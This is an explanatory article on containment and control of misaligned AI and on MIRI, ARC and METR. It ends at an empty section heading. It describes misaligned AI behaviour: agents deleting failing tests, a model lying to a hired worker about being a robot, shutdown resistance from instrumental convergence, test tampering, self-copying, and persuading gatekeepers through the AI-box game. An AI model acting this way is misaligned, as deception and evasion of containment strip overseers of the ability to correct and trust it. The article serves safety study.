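# Containment and control of misaligned AI systems, and the work of ARC and MIRI

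## What are containment and control, and what have ARC and MIRI to do with them?

Containment and control are safeguards against an AI system whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Containment limits how a system can affect the world, for example by restricting its network connections, the files it can change and the people it can talk to. Control is the broader effort to use a system safely even if its aims are bad. It relies on containment and on oversight by people or tools that watch what the system does and can stop it. Alignment is the attempt to give a system the right aims in the first place, and containment and control are for developers who cannot be sure it has worked.

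People were arguing about how to confine a machine smarter than its makers decades before anyone could build one. Two American non-profits recur in that argument, though neither mainly builds containment systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long held that confinement would fail against a much more intelligent system. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies whether the people outside can believe what the system inside reports, a question that any confinement scheme eventually raises.

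### Misalignment, containment and control

Suppose a software company asks an AI agent (a system that uses tools and takes actions with little supervision) to repair a program until it passes all its automatic tests, and the agent deletes the failing tests. This is a small, ordinary example of misalignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. An AI can meet this definition without having malice or a mind. One of the report's examples is a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and expose them, which nobody had designed it to do. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the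 agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Anyone who had watched only the training would have thought the agent was after the coin. The possibility of such mistakes is the basic reason for wanting safeguards that do not depend on judging a system's aims.

As an example of containment, the same company could give its agent a copy of the software on a computer with no internet access, so that the original is safe if the agent deletes something. Engineers call this sandboxing. A channel is any route by which information or influence passes between the system and the world. The agent's answers are also a channel, because the program it repaired leaves the sandbox as soon as somebody installs it.

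In an accounts department, control might mean that an agent prepares payments but cannot send them, and an employee approves each one before the bank acts on it. A second program flags unusual amounts, so that one safeguard can fail without disaster. Engineers call this defence in depth. The employee and the flagging program are the overseers, and the protection they provide is limited by their grounding, meaning how closely their assessments match the facts. For example, an employee who cannot tell a false invoice from a real one will approve payment of the false one.

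The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines "control" in the general sense, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. A thermostat, for example, would meet this definition. Researchers who write about misaligned AI add the condition that the influence must hold even if the system acts to undermine it.

The term "loss of control" is even less settled. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects existing definitions. Some writers mean that human oversight fails to constrain an AI, some that a system operates outside human control, and some that it actively undermines that control. Most are describing a takeover by a capable and misaligned system. The paper argues that this is too narrow, because people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, an agent could corrupt a power grid's software so that nobody, including the agent,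 controls the grid. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. Containment does little to prevent this, because people deliberately open the channels that containment would restrict.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

The standard classification of possible safeguards comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Bostrom treated controlling such AI as a version of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party (here humanity) has to get another (the machine) to act in its interest. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises his safeguards as two classes of method, capability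 control and motivation selection.

Capability control limits what the system can do. Boxing isolates it, physically or by restricting what it can sense and act on. Stunting runs it on weaker hardware or poorer data. Tripwires shut it down automatically if it shows signs of becoming dangerous. Incentive methods make it depend on a reward that people hand out.

Motivation selection means choosing the system's goals in advance. Its developers might write ethical principles into it or train it to keep within narrow bounds. They might instead give it a procedure for working out better moral rules than they could write themselves, or start from something already benign, such as a human brain, and make it more intelligent. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are a famous example of the first approach. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that the Laws depend on programmers being willing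 and able to install them, and on the machine being unable to get beyond them by itself.

Containment is a type of capability control, and its simplest form is boxing. Capability control and motivation selection overlap somewhat. Bostrom lists incentives under capability control, but they work through motivation, because a reward restrains only a system that wants it and expects to receive it. Alfonseca and colleagues note that a superintelligence might not trust people to deliver the reward. Bostrom recommended using capability control to supplement motivation selection, not replace it.

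Containment can be indispensable even as a supplement, because developers have to find out whether motivation selection worked. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) starts from that need. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks.) Developers learn what a new system can do and tends to do mainly by testing it, but testing a capable enough system may itself be dangerous, even when the tests are meant to show whether testing is safe. A container in the paper's sense must therefore stop the system from tampering with its surroundings without permission, and must also keep the researchers' observations accurate, so that their records show what the system actually did. Popular accounts of AI "escape" pay less attention to the second requirement, but without it developers couldn't rely on their test results,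 even if the system were perfectly sealed in.

Authors use different terms and definitions, which affects what they mean when they say containment has failed. Some use "confinement", "containment" and "boxing" for the same thing. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, reserve "confinement" for restrictions built into the AI's hardware or software. They use "containment" for any measure meant to keep an AI from a position in which it could dominate the world, including confinement, the policing of some AIs by other AIs, and measures taken by the rest of society. In their model containment fails only when an AI reaches that position, whereas Babcock and colleagues would count one unplanned connection to the internet during a test as a failure.

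### From thought experiment to engineering

The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all worried in print about machines that people might not be able to control. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called confining such a machine intrinsically impractical, because a mind thinking much faster than its keepers would eventually persuade them to release it. In the 2000s the debate moved to mailing lists and web forums, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, ran the "AI-box experiment", a role-playing game about whether a person could resist a confined AI's persuasion.

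Academic papers followed in 2012. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a study of the "confinement problem" and advised never letting such an AI out of its box. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. By then Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, had also written forum posts on boxing. These writers were mostly sceptical of it. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference article that forum members last revised in 2020, says a box is unlikely to hold an AGI in the long term, but that boxing may add some safety while developers work on something better.

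All of this concerned machines that did not exist. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an AGI capable enough to cause concern could be many decades away. They thought that only light precautions were necessary for the research of their day, or likely to be adopted, and complained that the stronger proposals would be too burdensome for a competitive project to use.

Language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text, changed the discussion. The first widely used chatbots resembled oracles almost by accident, since all they could do was reply. Developers then turned the models into agents by connecting them to web browsers, company files, payment systems and programming tools. They added these channels for commercial reasons. The older writers had asked whether anyone should let the machine out, but a company that employs agents has already done so to some degree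 and has to decide which channels a particular job requires. Bengio and colleagues accordingly treat loss of control as depending partly on where people deploy a system: how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with free access to a cloud-computing account may use the same model and pose very different risks.

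A field of research called "AI control" grew out of this situation. Its researchers design and test combinations of limits and monitoring that would let a developer get useful work from a model without first establishing that the model is aligned. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the field as still at an early stage.

### MIRI

By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky concluded that such an AI would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to make it do so. The institute turned most of its research to that problem, more than a decade before it came to be called "alignment". Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, decision theory and AI led to the forum LessWrong, where much of the argument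 about boxing took place. The institute took the name MIRI in 2013.

From 2013 to 2018 MIRI concentrated on the mathematical foundations of alignment. This research was about what a reliable reasoner would be, and had little to do with containing an unreliable one. By 2020 its leaders had grown pessimistic that their research, or anyone's, would succeed in time. After the success of ChatGPT they shifted much of their effort to addressing the public and policymakers, and in 2024 MIRI opened a programme on technical AI governance, which studies the technical side of regulating AI. MIRI's *Team* page lists Malo Bourgon as chief executive and Nate Soares as president, and still includes Yudkowsky among the leadership.

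MIRI now holds that human extinction is the default outcome if the leading companies succeed in building superintelligence, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody has solved alignment. Its scepticism about containment is part of that position. If a good enough box existed, the case for stopping would be much weaker, since developers could build the system first and check its aims afterwards. Much of MIRI's case therefore depends on its arguments against boxing, so they deserve careful examination.

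### ARC and METR

ARC is younger than MIRI and has a narrower focus. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) presented it as a new non-profit for research on "intent alignment", which means getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to the foundations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. People can reward only what looks good to them, so when they cannot tell a true report from a merely convincing one, the training cannot favour the true one. ARC's best-known problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), addresses this limitation by asking how to get a model to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe.

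An overseer of a contained system has the same difficulty as the person giving feedback, so ARC's work is relevant to containment even though ARC does not design containers. Christiano describes its current research as developing methods for "white-box" analysis of neural networks, which examines a network's internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs. ARC is a small organisation for such a large problem, and lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano.

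Christiano spent part of the intervening years in the US government, testing advanced models at the AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now ARC's executive director again. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has also appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security at the company. Christiano still advises the government, but the foundation says this work will exclude all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. Some of the people who assess AI companies' safeguards from outside therefore also help govern those companies.

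METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as a team at ARC. In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes and set up the team, then called ARC Evals, to explore how outsiders could evaluate the most advanced models, while Christiano kept working on theory. The team said in September 2023 that it would become an independent non-profit, and two months later it announced its current name in *ARC Evals is now METR*. METR says that Christiano, formerly an adviser and board member, is no longer affiliated with it.

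METR assesses whether leading AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that these horizons had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. This trend affects how much an overseer has to watch, although it does not measure any system's ability to escape containment. An agent that works longer before handing anything over leaves a longer record for a person or another program to read.

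## What failures are they meant to prevent?

A misaligned AI system can do serious harm only when three conditions hold at once. Its aims must differ from its developers' intentions in a way that matters, it must be capable enough to act on those aims, and it must have an opportunity, such as access to a bank account or an operator who follows its advice. Alignment research works on the system's aims. A developer could also reduce its capability, but rarely wants to, because customers pay for capability. Containment reduces the system's opportunities to do harm.

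In this threat model, an AI can have "aims" without having a settled plan. An agent that deletes failing tests may only be trying to get a passing result. A locked file would stop it just as well as it would stop an agent with a long-term scheme, but the scheming agent would then have a reason to look for another way in.

### What goes wrong, and whether anyone can undo it

The mildest failure is an action outside the assigned task. An agent tidying a customer database might delete records that it mistakes for duplicates, or email private details to the wrong people. The company can restore the records from a backup, but it can't recall a leaked document. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AGI trained only to get high scores at Super Mario Brothers to show how a system could overstep without any hostility. Human players already exploit bugs in the game to skip levels, and even to reach the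 largest number that its score counter can hold, 2³¹ − 1. Programmers see these as bugs, but to the AGI they would be part of the world, like jumping, and so would any faults in the software around the game. Nothing in its training would teach it to stay inside the game if leaving brought higher scores.

An agent might also gather resources its job doesn't require, such as computing time, money, passwords or permissions. The company running it may lose little at first, and can close an account or withdraw a permission once somebody notices. Until then, the developers' estimate of what the system can do is wrong. A safety assessment of an agent with one computer and a budget of fifty dollars doesn't apply to the same agent with a thousand computers.

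Copying is much harder to reverse. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, and the developer can't stop a copy on somebody else's computers by switching off the original. The copy still needs hardware, electricity and money to pay for them, so it might not last long. But the people looking for it would have to find every copy, and could never be sure that they had.

A system can do damage from inside its container by corrupting the work it hands over. It might write a program with a hidden weakness, or analyse a drug trial with a deliberate mistake. The client loses the value of the work and of anything that depends on it. The flaw may be easy to fix once found, but perhaps nobody will look for it, and a deliberate flaw can look identical to an honest error. Corrupted safety research is especially worrying because, if developers use one AI system to help design the safeguards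 for the next, it could weaken the defences against a more capable system.

An AI agent that can influence its operators is dangerous because it can get them to authorise what would otherwise be a breach. If it persuades an employee to give it a password, its later actions are authorised and may set off no alarm. The company can change the password in a minute, but the persuaded employee has lost their independent judgement and won't see a reason to, so someone else has to notice the problem first.

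Finally, a system might tamper with its own tests. Babcock and colleagues expect that a system that detects it is being tested will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested. Developers use test results to decide how much freedom to give a system, so a false result can weaken every other safeguard. If they discover the tampering, they can repeat the test. If they don't, they may release the system, which may do something irreversible before they learn of the mistake.

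### The two aims of a container

Babcock and colleagues divide their two aims, preventing tampering and keeping observations trustworthy, into six requirements. Three are mainly about tampering. The container should have no unintended channels, it should keep simultaneous tests from communicating with each other, and researchers should be able to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test so that nothing the system left behind can affect the next one.

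The other three requirements protect the observations. The system should have no direct control over the records of its own activity, so that a programmer who pauses it and looks inside sees the computation that actually took place, not one the system has faked. Automatic checks should shut the system down if it misbehaves, and it should be unable to remove them or examine them in detail. Tests should be reproducible, with the same inputs giving the same results, so that researchers can replay odd behaviour and study it.

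Babcock and colleagues point out that disconnecting the computer from every network, which is many people's first idea, removes some channels but does not protect the test data or the hardware. In 2016 they knew of no software that met all six requirements, though they believed engineers could build it mostly from existing techniques.

Even a container that met them all would deal with some failures better than others. It would make it difficult for the system to copy itself or gather resources, and would protect the tests. Corrupted work and influence over operators are harder to stop, because they pass through channels that the developers opened on purpose. Even a perfect record of an answer doesn't show whether the answer is true. Babcock and colleagues say that the container can only enforce a policy on who may talk to the system, and that the developers have to choose that policy.

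### Why very different goals could lead to the same behaviour

These failures are more worrying if many goals, rather than a few peculiar ones, would give a system a reason to resist its limits. The main argument that many would is instrumental convergence. This is the idea that systems with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, because staying in operation and having resources are useful for almost any purpose.

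MIRI's illustration comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom is a robot with a simple program. An outcome scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and the robot chooses the action with the highest expected score. Soon it has filled the cauldron and is 99.9% sure it's full. A person would stop there, but the robot's expected score is only 0.999, and another bucket might raise it slightly because the cauldron could have a leak. Flooding the workshop doesn't lower the score, so the robot keeps fetching water.

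Mickey then tries to switch the robot off. Let *p* be the probability that the cauldron ends up full if the robot keeps running, *q* the lower probability if somebody switches it off, and *s* the probability that somebody does. The robot's expected score is

(1 − *s*)*p* + *sq* = *p* − *s*(*p* − *q*).

Because *p* is greater than *q*, anything that lowers *s* raises the score. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown, although nobody gave it a survival instinct and it doesn't need to feel anything about being shut down.

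The algebra is the same whether the goal is to cure a disease or win at chess, as long as the system is more likely to succeed while it is running. It also applies to restrictions if *s* is the probability that somebody cuts off the robot's water supply. OpenAI similarly wrote in its 2023 safety report on the language model GPT-4 that a system will fail at its goal if it can't survive long enough or get the minimum resources it needs, even if the goal includes neither survival nor resources.

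One possible repair is to give the robot its point for stopping once somebody presses the off button. The robot then has a reason to make somebody press the button if stopping is easier than filling the cauldron, and a reason to prevent that if filling is easier. MIRI's researchers also considered adjusting the scores so that the robot expects the same score whether or not anybody presses the button. This removes its reason to interfere, but it also makes the robot behave as if nobody will ever press the button. It would let the button break, or build a second robot without one.

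Sceptics can accept the algebra and still doubt that it describes the systems companies build. The robot in the algebra ranks its actions by their effect on the state of the world, and its model of the world includes its own off switch. Developers build language models differently, by training them to predict text and then to produce responses that people or automatic checks score highly. A model could do both very well without having preferences about what happens after its response ends. Developers can also reward it for stopping when told to. On this view, training may or may not produce resistance to shutdown, and the way to find out is to study real models.

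MIRI replies that rewarding a behaviour doesn't determine the goal behind it. Natural selection favoured humans only for passing on their genes, but it produced people who value love, food and fun for their own sake and who use contraception. Training could leave a similar gap between what developers reward and what a model pursues. The analogy makes such a gap plausible, but it gives no way to predict which goals a particular model will have, or whether they will extend far enough into the future for shutdown to matter. MIRI's case is stronger for agents trained on long tasks, because this training rewards getting past obstacles, which can include restrictions.

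Containment doesn't require anyone to settle this dispute. Babcock and colleagues, who adapted an earlier list of AI "drives" by the researcher Steve Omohundro, claim only that a wide range of goal systems, "though certainly not all", would favour things like controlling the test environment or making copies. A developer who can't tell whether its system is one of these needs a container that will hold if it is. Even an agent with no lasting wish to survive could still work against its limits if they made its job harder.

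### ARC's test of GPT-4

An AI system that tries to copy itself can succeed only if it knows how. In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC tested whether the model could replicate and gather resources on its own. The researchers connected it to a simple program that let it run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. They wanted to know whether this agent, given a rented computer, a small amount of money and paid access to a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

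OpenAI reported that the versions of its model that ARC tested were "ineffective at the autonomous replication task". The experiments were preliminary, and ARC had not trained the model further for the task. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to do its own training of this kind and to test the final version of the model. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), the team's own account, also covers its tests of Anthropic's model Claude.

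One episode from the exercise became better known than the result. The model hired a worker through an online marketplace to solve a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. The worker asked, apparently half in jest, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The model could already mislead a person to get a task done, though it was nowhere near able to survive on its own, so the failures that containment is meant to prevent don't all become possible at the same level of capability.

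Later in 2023 the same team, by then called METR, named the abilities it was looking for "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined this as the ability to acquire resources, create copies and adapt to new challenges in the outside world. When OpenAI later tested GPT-4o on tasks of this kind, the model scored 0% across 100 trials but completed some of the steps. That score is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that can do nine steps of a ten-step task will score zero until it learns the tenth.

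### What current systems can do

METR's most recent measurements of autonomy cover general skill, not replication. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. The time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as the average since 2019. METR had to find harder tasks to measure this, having warned in May that its existing set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

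METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's horizon is measured by how long tasks would take a person new to the project, and that agents are typically several times faster when they succeed. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for that long. A horizon is also a poor guide to any single task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. So an overseer can't assume that an agent will fail at something dangerous just because the task would take a person longer than the agent's horizon.

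Outside analysts trust the trend more than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

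Models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system trying to survive on its own for months would presumably need some judgement as well as technical skill, though nobody knows how much.

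Skill at breaking into computers bears more directly on containment, because containers are largely made of software. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that a model had for the first time completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder simulation, which the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as having stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

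This makes capability and opportunity harder to separate, since a model that can find unknown weaknesses can create its own opportunities. The test conditions did favour the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing safeguards are a good reason not to assume that a criminal could do the same with the public version. Their absence is less reassuring to a developer worried about the model's own aims, because safeguards against harmful requests may not help when the harmful idea comes from the model. The missing security team matters more for containment, because a developer can watch its own system and stop it partway through, and even the fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours.

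## Can a contained system be useful and still be safe?

A company that contains an AI system still wants something from it, such as a repaired program or a new drug, and that output has to leave the container. MIRI's main objection to boxing is that, because of this, a box can be safe or useful but not both if the system inside is much more intelligent than the people outside.

### Safe but useless

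In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could stop an AI from affecting the world at all. People could, for example, bury its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. But developers want an AI to cure cancer or invent new technology, and both are ways of affecting the world. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes, had already called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". Alfonseca and colleagues similarly say that sealing a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, would mean giving up its enormous potential benefits.

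Suppose the developers let a contained AI talk to one person, Alice, who will build what it invents. The AI has no body, but it can now act in the physical world through her. If the invention is beyond any human inventor, Alice can't follow all the reasoning behind it. She orders parts and mixes chemicals because the AI told her to, and she can't tell whether the finished machine does only what it is supposed to do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking it to inspecting a machine from an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to trick you.

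Alice can be loyal and suspicious and still build the machine, because building it is her job. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently intelligent AI could probably talk her into setting it free, but their argument doesn't depend on this, although many readers think it does.

The argument that an open channel means a complete loss of safety is hard to fault when nobody can check the result, but it is weaker when people can. A bank lets its cashiers handle money without trusting every one of them, because counting the till limits what a dishonest cashier can take. Something similar might work for a very capable AI if some tasks are too hard for people to do but easy enough to check.

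MIRI also means more by "useful" than most people do. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, the use that matters is one big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system, which MIRI calls a "pivotal" use. An AI that does less may be harmless, but it doesn't prevent another company from causing a catastrophe six months later.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that companies won't keep their AIs contained. Companies profit from connecting AIs to the internet and to people's email, which creates far more activity than people can monitor. They argue that a company that held back would lose control of the future to a more reckless one.

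This claim fits what developers have done since the first chatbots. But it is about incentives and doesn't show that a box would fail if somebody used one. A law could require boxes, and then only the first argument would matter.

### The AI-box experiment

The idea that an AI could talk its way out of a box is famous in large part because of a game. In 2002 Yudkowsky kept meeting people who said they could refuse to release an AI, whatever it told them. He proposed a test by private text chat, in which he would play the AI and the sceptic would play the gatekeeper, who alone could let the AI out. They would talk for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper still refused, Yudkowsky would pay them.

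Yudkowsky's 2002 page on the experiment lists two games. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both let the AI out. (In a footnote to the newer page, Yudkowsky describes a $20 game the other way round, with the gatekeeper risking the money and Yudkowsky risking nothing.)

The players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and says he had already followed those for the AI player. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and can't consult friends, but may be as stubborn or illogical as they like. The AI player controls the results of any test in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one, and the gatekeeper can't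 declare that the cure killed the patients.

Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have fallen for it. The only hint he has given is that there was no special trick and no bribe.

People later offered stakes of thousands of dollars, and Yudkowsky played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two before he stopped. The gatekeeper who lost the first game has since said that they didn't care about the money and were curious about his methods. They doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Other people's games have had mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one defeat first-hand, while a LessWrong member who often played as the AI reported three wins and three losses by the end of 2013.

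Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is fair. They show that some people who felt sure they would refuse did not, but not how often this would happen. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. Because of the secrecy, nobody else can tell whether the winning arguments would work on a real guard. For instance, a gatekeeper who worries about AI might lose on purpose to publicise the danger, which a real guard would have no motive to do. On the other hand, a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

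The game doesn't test MIRI's main argument, in which Alice gets into trouble by accepting a blueprint. Under the rules, a gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a nanotechnology factory hasn't released the AI, so the AI hasn't won.

### How much a few bits can do

If conversation is too risky, overseers could allow only very short answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes that the box is perfect, that the oracle aims to escape, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually get it released. The paper proposes two designs. One gives the oracle a reason to answer as if nobody would ever read the answer, and the other limits how much information it can send. A short answer leaves little room for persuasion, but it can still greatly influence what people do.

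Suppose a drug company has a numbered list of 1,048,576 molecules and wants an AI to choose one for it to manufacture. The AI may answer only yes or no. The company first asks whether the best molecule is in the first half of the list, and each further question halves what remains. Since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, twenty answers single out one molecule. That is twenty bits, less than a computer normally uses to store three letters. If one molecule on the list is a slow poison that the company's tests would miss, a misaligned AI could pick it every time, while a company choosing at random would pick it about once in a million tries.

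The same arithmetic shows what a narrow channel is good for. Let *p* be the chance that any particular option on a list is disastrous, and *k* the number of yes-or-no answers. The AI can choose among at most 2ᵏ options, so the chance that it has a disastrous one to choose is at most

2ᵏ × *p*.

If people have prepared the options so carefully that *p* is one in a billion, twenty answers keep the risk to about one in a thousand. Thirty answers, or thirty bits, can distinguish more than a billion options, so the guarantee no longer holds. A page of ordinary English contains more than a thousand bits. The guarantee also requires that the AI had no part in drawing up the list and that the people who drew it up were right about *p*.

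Alfonseca and colleagues report Bostrom's view that even minimal channels can't fully guarantee safety. The calculation supports this, but it also shows that the risk can become small if people keep the channel narrow and choose the options well. However, they then lose most of the reason for asking a superintelligence, since it can't suggest anything they hadn't already thought of.

Arbital is an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. Its entry *AI boxing* describes the central difficulty as finding a channel through which the system can't manipulate its operators but can still send information important enough to change larger events. The entry's example of a channel that might be safe is a report that a particular theorem has a proof.

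### Answers that people can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works, whoever suggested it. Formal proofs are similar. The author writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same rules to a proof from a misaligned AI as to one from a person.

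AI systems now produce important proofs of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution, written in Lean, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, gives the best possible bound on how far the count of prime numbers up to a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge published no version for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

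The Lean community certified the proof the next day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) matches its checks to four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in the kernel. The first question needs human judgement, but answering it requires understanding only the statement and its definitions, not the 17 million lines. The last matters most if the author is misaligned, because a system trying only to pass the check could use a bug instead of a proof. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) similarly warns that a larger AI might exploit design flaws in mathematical software to manipulate its user.

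In mathematics, then, an untrusted system can be useful at very little risk. People now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, though nobody yet understands the whole proof. In principle, overseers could keep such a proof inside the container and let out only the kernel's verdict, which is a single bit. But mathematicians also want to learn the ideas, and for that they will have to read what the AI wrote or ask it to explain, both of which open a much wider channel.

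MIRI would probably reply that none of this is pivotal. According to Arbital's entry, extracting proofs might be safe, but there is no apparent way to save the world with them. People also have to state a theorem before an AI can prove it, and MIRI's researchers have found that most of their own mathematical work is thinking up theorems, not proving them. The reply works only if "useful" is meant in MIRI's demanding sense. Many people would be happy with an AI that did valuable work without solving the larger problem, provided that the checking also worked outside mathematics.

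Software comes closest. A company could ask an AI for a program along with a proof that it meets a specification. A sorting program's specification is short: the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. But nobody can write down everything they want from a web browser, and a proof covers only what is in the specification. Companies therefore rely mostly on tests, which sample a program's behaviour. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so if it misbehaves on only one, it will pass almost any set of tests.

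A correct answer can also be harmful. If an AI finds a flaw in widely used software, anyone can confirm that the flaw is real, but the same report helps defenders repair it and attackers exploit it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of conflict using games between a defender and an attacker. The games concern misuse by people, not misaligned AI. In one game, each player searches one of two places for a treasure. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets all of it, and otherwise they share it equally. A defender who alone knows where the treasure is gets three quarters of it on average. If the AI tells both players, the defender's share falls to half. In other games, the AI can help the defender without helping the attacker by revealing only part of what it knows. The conflict therefore isn't inevitable,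 but avoiding it requires care about which truths to publish.

Drugs are harder to check than software. A clinical trial resembles Lean's kernel in that it can test a drug regardless of who invented it. But if none of 3,000 volunteers suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, and a two-year trial can't detect harm that appears in the tenth year. People accept these gaps with ordinary drugs partly because nobody designed the molecule to evade testing, which a misaligned AI might do.

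Strategic advice is the hardest output to check. If a government asks an AI how to end a war, its analysts can verify the facts in the answer, but they can't find out whether the plan works without carrying it out. MIRI argues more generally that a powerful AI's outputs pass through a huge and partly unknown world before they have their effects. On this view, an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance is much weaker than people in that field. MIRI concludes that people couldn't check any output capable of saving the world well enough to use it safely. Nobody has proved this. Verified software for banks and power grids, for example, would give a hostile AI fewer ways to do damage, although it wouldn't stop anyone from building one.

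### Safeguards that don't have to be perfect

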